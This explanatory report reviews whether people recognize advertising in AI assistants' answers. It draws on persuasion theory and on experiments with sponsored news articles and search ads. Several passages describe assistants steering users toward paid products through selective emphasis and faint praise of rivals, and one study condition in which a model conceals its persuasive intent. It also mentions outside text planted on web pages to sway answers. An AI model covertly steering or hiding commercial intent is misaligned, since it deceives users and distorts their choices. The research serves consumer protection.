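# Whether users recognize commercial content in AI assistants' answers

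## What commercial content in an AI answer is, and what it means to recognize it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot answer questions in prose, and many people now ask them what to buy. The assistants are expensive to run and most users pay nothing, so several of the companies behind them have started to carry advertising. Commercial content in an AI answer is anything included, or worded a certain way, because someone paid or stands to profit. It can be an advertisement in a box or a slightly more favorable adjective. Many countries require advertisers to disclose their advertising. A disclosure is any notice that content is commercial, and it protects people only if they see it and understand what it means.

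Researchers studied this problem in newspapers and on search pages long before chatbots existed. Much of their work concerns native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, such as an article paid for by a bank and printed in the newspaper's own typeface. The advertising researcher Jörg Matthes distinguishes this from product placement, where a brand appears inside content that has another purpose. An ad in an AI answer can resemble either. This affects how far the older findings apply to AI answers, because a reader may have to find a paid half-sentence in a page of unpaid advice rather than judge whether a whole article is an ad.

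### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant which air purifier to buy for a small bedroom, and the maker of a model called the Halden has paid for promotion. (The Halden and its rivals here, the Brisa and the Mori, are invented.)

The assistant might compare all three on noise, price and filter costs, and end its answer there. A box below the answer shows a picture of the Halden with the word "Sponsored". This is a separate sponsored unit, and it is the easy case for labelling because a label is a disclosure attached to a particular item, and the box shows where that item begins and ends. Qiu and Mei (2026) found in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that the major documented products worked roughly this way as of May 2026.

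The assistant might also show a row of five product cards, with the Halden first because its maker paid. Each card is a separate item, so it can also be clearly labeled. But users who see "Sponsored" on a card can't tell whether the maker paid to have the product included, to have it placed higher in the row or to have it described favorably. They also can't tell from the label which purifier the paid card displaced.

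A woven-in ad is promotional text written into the sentences of the answer. For example, an answer might say, "Choose a filter that suits the size of the room, and if you sleep lightly, the Halden's night mode is hard to beat." Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that works like this. Their software assigns a topic to the user's request, drafts a profile of the user's interests and personality from the chat history, randomly picks one of ten products listed for that topic, and instructs the language model to work it into the reply. It keeps the same product until the conversation changes subject. A label could mark the promotional sentence, with a highlight or a bracketed word, or the answer as a whole. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, distinguish overt woven-in ads, which use gushing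 vocabulary or take up a lot of the answer, from covert ones, which may only mention the product as one option among several. Highlighting works best on overt ads, because a highlight on a covert ad would mark a phrase that looks harmless.

Finally, the answer might contain no visible ad. The assistant names all three purifiers, and every sentence is true. But the Halden gets four lively sentences about quiet nights, while the Brisa "also cleans the air" and the Mori comes with a warning that some owners dislike its filters. This is steering, which means favouring a paid option through selection, emphasis or faint praise of its rivals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) call the caveats "active hedging" and the flat treatment "understated description". A label on the Halden's name would miss both, because they appear in the sentences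 about the Brisa and the Mori. Qiu and Mei write of framing in general that there is "no localized span to label". That leaves a notice on the whole answer, or on the whole assistant.

The same divide appears in engineering proposals for selling ads in AI answers. In some of the auctions that Heineking and colleagues review, advertisers bid for a position in the response, so the ad remains a separate unit with a beginning and an end. In others, bids shift the probabilities the model uses to pick each word. The whole response may then favor the highest bidder, and even the company running the assistant would struggle to identify which words were the ad.

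Qiu and Mei offer a definition of commercial influence that shows what any label leaves out. They define it as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the context, such as the conversation so far. The symbol π stands for the commercial intervention and ∅ for its absence, and "do" means that someone deliberately set that condition. If the assistant would recommend the Halden to this user 30 times in 100 without the payment and 70 times in 100 with it, the influence is 40 percentage points. The user sees only the answer produced with the payment. So even a shopper who spots a woven-in ad cannot easily correct for it, because the answer doesn't show which purifier the assistant would otherwise have recommended.

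An answer can also have commercial influence without naming a product. For example, an assistant asked about a dusty bedroom could focus on air purifiers and leave out the advice to wash the bedding more often. This would help every purifier maker without mentioning any of them. Qiu and Mei call this content framing. They also describe behavioral redirection, such as suggesting a next step that leads to a particular shop, and preference shaping, which builds up over many conversations and may not be detectable in any single one. They add that outsiders can influence an answer by planting text on web pages that the assistant reads. In that case, the company responsible for labeling the answer may not know there is anything to label.

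### Noticing, recognition, understanding, choice

Noticing means seeing the disclosure. Ad recognition means correctly identifying a particular piece of content as advertising. Understanding means knowing who paid, which part of the answer was affected, and how. This understanding may or may not change what the person chooses.

The purifier shopper can pass any of these steps and fail the next. One shopper notices the "Sponsored" label on the box but does not recognize the ad, because she thinks Halden sponsors the assistant the way a brewery sponsors a football club, and that the box is the assistant's own recommendation. Another recognizes that the first card in the row is an ad but does not fully understand the arrangement, because he assumes the advertiser bought only the position, when it also bought the description. A third understands the whole arrangement and buys the Halden anyway,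 because it is quiet and within budget.

Nothing has gone wrong in the third case, so purchases are a poor test of comprehension. Rejecting the promoted product doesn't show that a user recognized the commercial content either, since someone put off by a gushing tone may pick the Brisa without suspecting that money was involved.

The steps in the chain also don't have to happen in order. A shopper can recognize an ad woven into an answer from its wording alone, even when there is no disclosure to notice. A suspicious shopper can also mistake honest praise of the Mori for an ad, and a fair test has to subtract such false alarms from its score.

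General notices are especially likely to make people aware of commercial content without helping them understand where or how it affects an answer. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns chatbots that adapt their persuasion to signals from the user's body, raises the worry that a disclosure could reveal the tactic without revealing when or how any particular response was adapted. Similarly, a line at the top of a chat saying that answers may include paid recommendations doesn't tell a shopper which recommendations are paid.

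### The persuasion knowledge model

Most experiments on disguised advertising borrow their reasoning from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Persuasion knowledge is what people know about attempts to influence them: who makes the attempts, what those people want, and which tactics they use. People build it up over a lifetime of watching television ads and dealing with salespeople.

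*The Washing Knowledge Model*, by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, describes an agent, usually a marketer, who tries to influence a target, usually a consumer. The persuasion episode is what the target can directly observe, such as a sales pitch. The persuasion attempt is the target's interpretation of what the agent is doing. To respond, the target draws on knowledge of the topic (such as air purifiers), of the agent (the company and its motives) and of persuasion itself. Friestad and Wright call the response "coping", which covers whatever the target does to pursue their own goals, including buying the product.

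In this model, people use their persuasion knowledge, however much they have, only when they recognize a persuasion tactic. They then reinterpret the message, which *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022) calls the change of meaning principle. For example, readers take "The Halden's night mode is hard to beat" as a finding when it comes from a neutral adviser, but as a slogan once they know that Halden paid for it.

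It follows that a label should work by triggering recognition, so a label that people overlook or misread should have no effect. Wording that reveals the content's purpose should have more effect than wording that only describes its source. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests this difference outside advertising by comparing a banner that tells users they are chatting with an AI chatbot with one that tells them the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The second banner is an intent disclosure, a notice of what the system is trying to get the user to do.

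Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) infer from the model that people's ability to recognize a persuasion attempt depends on having seen similar content before, and that disguised formats change faster than people can learn their cues. On this view, users should be bad at spotting ads in AI answers at first and improve as the formats settle down. Someone familiar with purifier commercials may still not know how an assistant earns money.

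Nielsen and colleagues add, from Campbell and Kirmani's 2000 work on face-to-face selling, that people use their persuasion knowledge less when the seller's motives are hidden and the situation is mentally demanding. Steering in an AI assistant's long technical comparison fits that description rather well.

The model does not predict that recognition lowers sales. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, argue that thinking about a seller's tactic can make people view the seller more favourably when the tactic is credible. This flexibility helps the model describe people but makes it harder to test, because it can explain a label's effect afterwards whether purchases fall, stay the same or rise. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, call for more theory to explain the effects researchers have observed, and for research beyond traditional advertising.

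### The covert advertising recognition and effects model

Friestad and Wright's model explains much about what happens after recognition but little about how recognition occurs. Wojdynski and Evans proposed the covert advertising recognition and effects (CARE) model in 2020 to fill that gap. Amazeen (2021) explains in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* that the new model was needed because earlier theories assumed the audience already knew a message was meant to persuade them, which is not a safe assumption for disguised ads.

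CARE begins with the conditions under which someone encounters the ad. These include the message and its surroundings, such as the device, and the person's ability and motivation to process the content at that moment. A small screen or a noisy train reduces that ability. Amazeen's experiments varied motivation by telling some participants to read an article only as long as it held their interest, and others to read it carefully to the end because they would be asked about its source.

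Readers can recognize an ad in two ways. In top-down processing, the reader sees a disclosure and concludes that the content is an ad. In bottom-up processing, the reader infers this from the content and context, such as a repeated brand name or a tone that doesn't fit. Either way, recognition activates an "advertising schema", a mental category built from past experience, and the reader then treats the message as an ad. The effects on belief and purchase depend on that recognition and on how the reader perceives the ad's information and presentation.

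Under the model, clear wording and prominence help only readers who are both able and motivated to process a label. A large screen, for example, does little for someone who isn't interested. Labels should also matter most where bottom-up cues are weakest, as in an ad woven into an answer in the assistant's own style. Experiments may not reflect ordinary use, because participants who expect questions afterwards may read more carefully than a shopper would.

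CARE fits steering poorly because the model is about classifying a message correctly as an ad or something else, and the biased comparison of three purifiers is partly an ad and partly advice. Users who treat the whole answer as advertising dismiss true information about filters, but if they treat it as advice, they accept the bias.

### Why a conversation might change things

Salvi and colleagues argue that chat removes the boundary older media kept between ads and other content. On a search page, people can scroll past the paid results, install an ad blocker or learn where ads usually appear. In a chat, the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes all the text. The style doesn't change when an ad begins, and ads have no fixed place, so readers can't use habits learned elsewhere to spot them. Personalization may remove another cue, because an ad that closely fits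 the user's stated problem looks exactly like good help.

Trust could make commercial content harder to recognize. Salvi and colleagues suggest that users come to see the assistant as impartial and authoritative, and Tang and colleagues worry that people who treat a chatbot as their main source may never learn that competing products exist. In the persuasion knowledge model, a user who sees the assistant as an adviser has not identified a persuasion agent to be wary of.

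On the other hand, a user can question an assistant, which a reader can't do with a newspaper article. The shopper can type "did anyone pay you to mention the Halden?" or ask for the strongest argument for the Brisa. Tang and colleagues discuss putting ad controls and explanations in the conversation itself. A longer exchange also gives the user more to judge by, such as a brand that appears in every reply.

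Asking the assistant whether content is paid can fail in two ways. The assistant must have accurate information about the payment and disclose it when asked, which an operator can prevent. In one condition of Salvi and colleagues' study, for example, the model conceals its persuasive intent. The user must also suspect something before asking, and a user who does is already close to recognizing the content as commercial. These are all hypotheses. If the pessimistic ones are right, people should miss ads woven into the answer more often than ads in separate boxes, and miss steering most often. If asking helps, users who can question the assistant should identify paid content more accurately than users who can only read.

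### How researchers measure recognition

An open question asks people what they saw, or what the content was for, without mentioning advertising. Anyone who answers "it was trying to sell me a Halden" has almost certainly recognized the ad. But people leave out things they knew but didn't think worth writing down, so open questions tend to undercount those who recognized it.

With prompted questions, researchers ask users directly whether the answer contained advertising. This identifies people who noticed advertising without mentioning it, but it also suggests the idea to people who had not thought of it, so a "yes" may be a memory or a guess.

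Asking people to point to the ad is more demanding, and it comes closer to ad recognition as defined above. Salvi and colleagues had participants choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were sponsored, asked whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and then asked those who said yes which products the system had favoured. Their accuracy score is the share of the named products that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. This differs from the percentage of people who caught the ads, because a participant who names one sponsored book and overlooks two others gets full marks, and one who says yes and then guesses will be right about one time in five. Asking people to point has a more basic problem when the content is steering, since the evidence may be a dull sentence about a rival product, and nobody would call that sentence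 an ad.

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. *Blending in or standing out?* applies it to native ads on social media and relies partly on the eye-mind hypothesis, the assumption that people process what they look at. Eye tracking can show that someone never looked at a label, which no questionnaire can do reliably. But a glance at the word "Sponsored" doesn't show that the person took it in, and looking at an ad woven into the text shows only that the person was reading.

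Clicks and choices record behaviour without relying on self-report. Inferring from them what people believed or wanted is known as revealed preference. Salvi and colleagues recorded whether participants picked a sponsored book, then offered them a dollar in place of it, and repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. Repeating the offer is useful because a single choice doesn't show whether the person understood that the book was sponsored. A person who gives up the book on learning about the sponsorship shows that the information mattered to them, and probably that they had not fully taken it in before.

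## Experiments with sponsored news articles

The best-studied kind of native advertising is the sponsored news article, which is often distinguished from the publisher's own reporting only by a small label. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, cite a count in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites ran native advertising in 2015–2016. They also tested whether readers can recognize such ads.

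### How many readers recognize the ad

Amazeen and Wojdynski ran their experiment early in 2017. The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of 800 American adults, and each read one web page. Most read a 515-word article about smartphone banking, based on a real native ad for Bank of America. The page looked like either Vox, an online-only news site, or a major newspaper. In the newspaper version, liberals saw the New York Times and conservatives saw the Wall Street Journal, so that few people would distrust the page for political reasons.

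Every version of the article had the same text but a different disclosure. The label read "partner content", "sponsored content" or "paid advertisement from" the sponsor. It appeared in small, pale gray type or in large type on a red box, with or without the bank's logo.

After reading, people wrote down what they had been thinking about, did an unrelated task, and answered questions about the publisher. The researchers also asked whether there had been any advertising on the page and, if so, where it was and why it seemed like advertising. They counted people as recognizing the ad if they said that the article or the whole page was, or seemed like, an ad. By this measure, 9% of the people who read the sponsored article recognized it as an ad.

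Earlier experiments had also found that few readers recognize sponsored articles as ads. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) had 242 people read two online stories, one ordinary and the other a native ad that quoted an executive of an invented company. Seventeen people, or 7%, identified the ad, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17% did. In the Boston University essay *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, Amazeen reports that, across studies, typically fewer than one in four people recognize native ads.

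Two of these headline results almost certainly come from the same readers. Boston University's *In the Fake News Era, Native Ads Are Muddying the Waters* covers a later paper by Amazeen and Wojdynski on 738 adults, more than nine in ten of whom took the ad for an article. The 2018 paper also reports 738 people in its sponsored-article groups. Gold (2025), writing in December about Amazeen's new book, still put recognition at 9%. If that figure also comes from the 2017 survey, as seems likely, readers have had almost nine years since then to get used to native ads. Wojdynski expected recognition to change as the novelty wore off.

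### What counts as recognizing an ad

The 9% figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked. Nearly half of the 800 participants (48%) said that the page contained advertising. About 60 of them had seen a version with an ordinary display ad, but even if all 60 said yes, at least 43% of those who read the sponsored article must have said yes too. When asked where the advertising was, most of the sponsored-article readers who had said yes did not mention the article. A yes-or-no question alone would therefore have produced a recognition rate more than four times as high, mostly by counting people who had not recognized the article as advertising.

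The stricter test can also err by missing readers who recognized that the article was sponsored. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some people may have taken "advertising" to mean only display ads. Such readers could have known that a bank had paid for the article and still answered no. The experiment could not identify them because only people who answered yes got the follow-up questions.

The 60 or so people in the display-ad groups read the same article with no label and a reporter's byline. Two of them, about 3%, said that the whole article was advertising, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. Their answers give a rough idea of how often readers call this article an ad when it isn't labeled as one. Among readers who saw the label "partner content", a similar share, 3.4%, recognized the ad.

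Net recognition is the share of people who report an ad after being shown one, minus the share who report one in an ad-free control group (the false-alarm rate). The best available estimate of net recognition for "partner content" is roughly zero. However, the comparison group wasn't quite free of ads, and its false-alarm rate is based on only two people, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 10%.

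### Which words work

The table compares results for different labels. The two rows from Wojdynski and Evans's first experiment are estimates. The University of Georgia reports that readers were seven times more likely to identify the ad when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than terms such as "brand voice" or "presented by". If half of the readers saw each kind of wording, about 15 of the 17 people who recognized the ad must have seen the first kind and about 2 the second.

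| Label on the article | Experiment | Readers who identified it as an ad |
|---|---|---|
| No label, reporter's byline | Amazeen and Wojdynski | about 3% |
| "Partner content" | Amazeen and Wojdynski | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | Amazeen and Wojdynski | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | Amazeen and Wojdynski | 12.0% |
| "Brand voice" or "presented by" | Wojdynski and Evans, first experiment | about 2% (estimate) |
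| "Advertising" or "sponsored" | Wojdynski and Evans, first experiment | about 12% (estimate) |
| "Sponsored content" | Wojdynski and Evans, eye-tracking experiment | 17% |

The vague labels "partner content", "brand voice" and "presented by" did very badly. A reader could take any of them for the name of a newspaper section. The difference of 2.2 percentage points between "sponsored content" and "paid advertisement from" is much less certain. About 246 people saw each wording, and with groups of that size the difference could easily be chance.

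Amazeen and Muddiman (2017), in *Saving media or trading on trust?*, cite industry research in which most people did not understand what the label "sponsored" meant. A reader may think that the sponsor paid for the coverage but did not influence what was written.

Not every experiment found that wording matters. In *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles*, a 2016 experiment with 343 people, Wojdynski varied the label's wording, visual prominence, logo and distance from the article. Prominence and the logo raised the odds of recognition, but clearer wording had no significant effect, possibly because so few people recognize the ad under any label. When only a dozen or two people recognize it, a real difference between wordings can go undetected, and a large ratio such as "seven times more likely" can depend on a couple of readers.

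Even with the best labels, most readers did not recognize the ad. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, the red box raised recognition from 5.5% to 11.0%, and the logo raised it from 6.6% to 10.5%, although the logo's effect was only marginally significant. If these effects combine as the researchers' statistical model assumes, about 19% of readers would recognize an ad labeled with the most explicit wording in a red box with a logo. Publishers would probably consider that label ugly. Amazeen and Wojdynski note that many of the designs they tested are more noticeable than advertisers would want, and they cite evidence from the media scholar Mara Einstein that publishers have toned labels down after advertisers complained.

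### Readers who miss the label and readers who misread it

Making the label larger or placing it better may help readers who didn't notice it, but readers who noticed but misunderstood it need different wording.

Wojdynski and Evans used eye tracking to test how the position of the label on a sponsored news article affects whether readers notice it. When the label was at the top of the article, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Readers also recognized the article as an ad more often when the label was in the middle than when it was at the top. They attribute the effect of position on recognition to whether readers looked at the label.

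Readers can miss a label above the headline because most of them start at the headline, which is larger and darker than anything near it, and then read downward. The label also sits where websites put menus and banner ads, which people have learned over years to ignore. A label between two paragraphs is directly in the reader's path. Some readers leave before reaching a label at the bottom, and the rest have already read the article as news by then.

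This is awkward for regulators and publishers because the US Federal Trade Commission had recommended putting the label at the top, according to the University of Georgia, and most publishers put it there, according to Amazeen's essay for Boston University.

Better placement would not have solved most of the problem, though. If Wojdynski and Evans assigned equal numbers of people to each position, about 63 readers in 100 looked at the label and 17 in 100 recognized the article as an ad. So at least 46 in 100 looked at the label and still didn't recognize the ad, compared with 37 who never looked. Some of those 46 probably glanced at the words without reading them. Others may have known that a company was involved without calling the article advertising.

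*The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* reports that adding the sponsor's logo made people more likely to recognize the article as advertising, but also more likely to mistake the label itself for a separate display ad. These readers read the label and correctly understood that a company had paid for something, but they didn't realize the label referred to the article. Amazeen and Wojdynski still recommend including a logo, and their results lean in its favor. However, researchers who only ask "did you see any advertising?" would wrongly count these readers as having recognized the article as advertising.

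### Warning people beforehand

Amazeen and Muddiman found that a forewarning, a notice about native advertising that tells readers what to look for before they see any, made readers more likely to recognize the ad. They took the idea from inoculation theory, which holds that people resist persuasion better after a warning that it is coming.

In a 2020 experiment, *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance*, readers received a sponsorship label, a forewarning, both, or neither. The label alone was not necessarily enough to alert them. It increased their distrust of the promotional content more when they had also received the forewarning or already knew a good deal about how media work.

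Warning readers about sponsored articles might help them recognize ads, or it might only make them suspicious of everything. To find out which, researchers would also have to show warned readers an unsponsored article and count how many call it an ad. If false alarms rise as fast as correct answers, the warning has not helped readers tell ads from news.

### What disclosure does on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 61 papers to estimate average effects, including experiments on articles, blogs, video games and product placement in television programs. It included only studies that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't, which excluded Wojdynski and Evans because they showed every reader some kind of label.

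Eisend and colleagues express each effect as a correlation, which is zero if disclosure makes no difference.

| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | Yes |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.110 | Yes |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.108 | Yes |
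| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | Yes |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 | No |

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.255 is about equivalent to a label raising recognition from 5% to 22%, or from 37% to 63%. Disclosure therefore makes a real difference but can still leave most people unaware. The effect on recognition also varied between studies by far more than chance would explain, so the average is of little use for predicting how well a particular label will work.

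On average, labels have close to zero effect on whether people say they would buy. This result comes from the largest pool of participants in the table, about 138,000 people, but it doesn't cover actual purchases. It offers some reassurance to companies that worry an honest label will reduce sales.

Eisend and colleagues also found that disclosures correlated more strongly with recognition when they contained the word "advertising" (0.418) than when they didn't (0.204). This supports the two article experiments in which wording mattered. The correlation was also higher in samples made up only of people who were aware of the disclosure (0.396) than in the rest (0.209). *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, an earlier review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, similarly found that few people are aware of disclosures but that those who are use their persuasion knowledge.

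Disclosures improved understanding more when they stated an intent to persuade (a correlation of 0.449) than when they did not (0.203). Only six of the 63 results on understanding came from disclosures that stated this intent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In these studies, "understanding" means only recognizing that the content is meant to sell or persuade, not knowing the whole arrangement behind it.

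Even so, recognizing content as advertising had different effects from understanding that it was meant to persuade. When Eisend and colleagues modeled how disclosure affects opinion, understanding the persuasive intent lowered people's opinion of the brand considerably. Recognition mainly helped people remember the brand and had no significant effect on how they felt about it, so readers can evidently recognize an article as advertising without reading it much differently.

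Credibility and attitudes toward the brand both fell sharply when the disclosure came after the content. For credibility, the correlation was −0.423, compared with −0.014 for other timings. People who learn at the end that they have been reading an ad may feel tricked. Disclosures did almost nothing to help children and adolescents recognize advertising (a correlation of 0.019, compared with 0.300 for adults).

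### Why publishers may prefer weak labels

Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers who recognized the sponsored article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale. Those who did not recognize it rated the publisher at 4.46, about the same as people who saw an ordinary display ad. This suggests that the publisher lost credibility only with readers who recognized the ad.

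The comparison is weaker than it looks because readers were not assigned to recognize the ad. Readers who recognized it were younger and better educated, and they may already have thought less of the publisher. The same problem affects the finding that people who recognized the ad felt warmer toward journalism. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that spotting an ad presented as news may have made them appreciate real journalism, but people who already value journalism may also read more carefully.

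Some of the groups are also very small. Amazeen and Muddiman concluded that recognizing an ad hurts online publishers more than traditional ones. Amazeen's slides show that only ten people recognized the ad on the traditional publisher's page and nine on the online publisher's.

### How far to trust the experiments

In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, people followed a survey's instructions to read an article, so some of them must have read further than they otherwise would have and had a better chance of seeing the label. But they had nothing at stake, so they had less reason to wonder who wrote the article than someone reading about banks in order to choose one.

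The delay before the questions is a more serious problem. Amazeen and Wojdynski also asked participants to pick the news organization whose page they had just read from a list of five. Only 27% of those who had seen Vox and 40% of those who had seen a newspaper answered correctly. Since most participants couldn't identify the publication, some had probably also forgotten a label that they had noticed and understood, so the recognition rate measures memory as well as comprehension.

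Each person also read only one sponsored article, and everyone in the 2017 experiment read the same one, which was short and only moderately interesting. Readers might have recognized a gushing article as advertising even without a label, and a better article might have fooled more of them. A single exposure can't show whether readers learn to recognize sponsored articles over time, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

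These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't explain the differences between labels, since everyone in an experiment had the same delay and the same dull article. So the finding that "partner content" does worse than plainer words is more reliable than the claim that 9% of readers can recognize a native ad.

### From articles to AI answers

The results on wording should carry over fairly well to separate sponsored units in AI assistants, such as boxes or product cards. AI companies have to choose among the same words to label them, and people understand "sponsored" the same way in a chat as in a newspaper. Eisend and colleagues found no difference between online and offline media, which offers mild support for this, although none of those media were conversational.

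The position effect probably runs in the same direction in AI answers. Someone who has just asked which air purifier to buy will look for the answer, so a notice above it is easy to skip, and one beside the recommendation is harder to miss. The 40% and 90% figures come from news pages, where a headline draws the eye. Most AI answers have no headline, so the percentages for them are unlikely to match.

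The logo result suggests a risk for AI answers that combine several kinds of commercial content. Some readers mistook the article's label for a separate ad and took the article for news. In an AI answer, a "Sponsored" box really is a separate ad. If the assistant has also favored the Halden in its own sentences, a careful user may conclude that the box contains all the advertising, so an accurate label could make the steering harder to suspect. The article experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the advertiser had paid for the whole article.

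The main limit on using these experiments to predict how people will respond to ads and steering woven into an assistant's answers is that a sponsored article has one correct classification. A single label can cover all of it, including whatever the advertiser left out. Amazeen (2022), writing about an analysis of nearly 3,000 real native ads, gives the example of an article that did not mention its sponsor's financing of the controversial Dakota Access oil pipeline. A reader who knows that the company paid for the article can at least guess that something unflattering is missing. If an assistant labels only one promotional sentence, the user has no such reason to suspect omissions in the rest of the answer.

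## Experiments on search results

Search pages resemble AI answers more closely than news articles do. The user has asked for something and wants to act on what comes back, and the page mixes ads with unpaid ("organic") results. The ads often answer the question too, so someone who searches for air purifiers and clicks an ad for one may be happy with it. Researchers have therefore had to ask whether people can pick out the ads and whether it makes any difference to them when they can't.

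### Changing the words on the label

Google labeled its search ads "Sponsored links" from 2002 until November 2010, when it switched to "Ads". In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) compared both labels with "Paid Advertisement", the phrase the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sought in earlier cases about disguised advertising. They had reason to doubt the word "sponsored", because one searcher in interviews that Consumer WebWatch published in 2003 said that "sponsored sounds like charity".

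Participants used a browser window supplied by the experimenters to find three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress, and then to find three treatments for leukemia. The window fetched real pages from search engines but replaced the ad labels, so people could search and click as usual without knowing that anyone had changed the page.

With "Paid Advertisement" labels, people clicked 25% fewer ads than with "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than with "Ads". Clicks on organic results hardly changed. Edelman and Gilchrist also asked participants how many ads they had clicked, because the stern wording could have reduced clicks just by scaring people away from useful ads. The answers were more accurate under "Paid Advertisement", which suggests that people understood better what they were clicking. The effect came from the mattress task, since few people clicked any ads while reading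 about leukemia. It was largest among people without college degrees and people who seldom used the internet.

Both percentages are less reliable than they appear, because they come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, education, income and other traits. Before adjustment, people clicked an average of 2.31 ads under "Sponsored links", 1.99 under "Ads" and 1.90 under "Paid Advertisement". That is a reduction of 18% for "Paid Advertisement" compared with "Sponsored links", and 4% compared with "Ads". If random assignment had produced similar groups, adjusting for people's traits shouldn't have turned 4% into 27%.

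The groups may have become less similar after the experiment began. Edelman and Gilchrist dropped 274 of their 723 participants, mostly because they hadn't used the window or hadn't seen any ads. They also dropped the heaviest clickers, 13 from the "Paid Advertisement" group but only 3 from the "Sponsored links" group. Heavy clickers presumably click more ads, so excluding them probably made the "Paid Advertisement" label look more effective than it was. The result is in the same direction as in the article experiments, where plain wording worked better than vague wording, but the effect could be anything from negligible to a quarter of all ad clicks.

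### Asking people to mark the ads

For *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017), a market research firm showed 1,000 German internet users five screenshots of Google results pages in December 2013. Participants had to mark every ad on three of the pages and every unpaid result on the other two. The first page was blurred, so participants could judge only by its layout.

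| Page | What to mark | Marked everything correctly | Confused at least one ad with an organic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred page | Ads | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Help with taxes | Ads | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| "Buy glasses" | Unpaid results | 19.0% | 27.6% |
| "Vivienne Westwood" | Ads | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% | 29.4% |

Only 1.3% of participants got all five pages right. They did worst on the crowded pages. The laptop page had text ads above the results, text and picture ads on the right, and a box of Google Shopping products in the middle of the organic results. The box looked commercial, but its listings were free at the time. Google later turned them into ads, so someone who had correctly learned that the box was unpaid would soon have been wrong.

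These scores are strict, because a person who finds three ads out of four fails. On the tax page, 66% of participants marked at least one ad and no organic results. That figure must include the 35% who found every ad, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. As with the sponsored articles, changing the scoring rule can double or halve the recognition rate. Someone choosing a tax adviser needs to know whether the result they are about to click is an ad, and probably doesn't care about another ad at the bottom right of the page.

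More than 90% of participants gave themselves one of the top two grades for searching with Google, but these grades had no significant relation to how well they did on the first three pages. Knowing about the search business helped more. Of the people who knew that companies could pay for a better listing and thought that users could tell paid listings from unpaid ones, 47% found all the ads on the tax page. But when Lewandowski and colleagues asked people in this group how the ads differed, only 37 named all three distinguishing features.

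A later German survey penalized wrong answers as well as missed ones. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested 2,012 people in early 2020, about half of them on phones. They scored each person on each page as

(ads marked − organic results marked as ads) ÷ ads on the page.

A perfect answer scores 1, and someone who marks everything as an ad on a page with four ads and ten organic results scores −1.5. On a simple page about tax returns, viewed on a large screen, the average score was 0.63. That average leaves out the 20% of people who said the page had no ads. The formula would give them zero, and including them would lower the average to about 0.50.

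People did worse on crowded pages, and on the simple pages they did worse on phones. Schultheiß and Lewandowski suggest that phone users did worse because Google had started putting a small website icon beside each organic result on phones, in the same spot where ads carried their label. An assistant's designers could similarly weaken a "Sponsored" tag without changing it, by putting similar tags on everything else.

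People who trusted Google less were slightly better at finding the ads, which weakly supports the worry that trust in an assistant makes commercial content harder to recognize. The correlations were tiny (0.12 and 0.04 for the two trust questions), and the survey can't show whether distrust made people look harder or knowledge made them distrustful.

The survey also asked people to mark results that website owners could have pushed up the page by optimizing their sites for search engines, a form of commercial influence that involves no payment to Google. Google users scored 0.51 on average for finding ads but only 0.09 for finding these results, even though the survey had just explained both practices. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a person who wrongly marked a row of eight shopping ads lost a lot of points. Still, people seem to understand paid ads much better than search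 engine optimization.

The most recent figure comes from *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which found that 51% of search engine users could identify sponsored links among search results. The share was 59% among people over 65 and 37% among people aged 16 to 24. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's article experiment, by contrast, younger readers recognized the ad more often than older readers. Given these opposite results, there is no good reason to assume that young people will be better at spotting ads in AI answers because they use AI more.

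As in Germany, more people are confident that they can recognize advertising than actually can. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), which draws on a survey of 7,533 adults in late 2025, 81% were confident that they could recognize it, which gives them little reason to look for a label. The gap of 30 percentage points between confidence and ability is only a rough guide, because the confidence question covered advertising in general and Ofcom had changed its survey methods.

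### "Blurred Lines"

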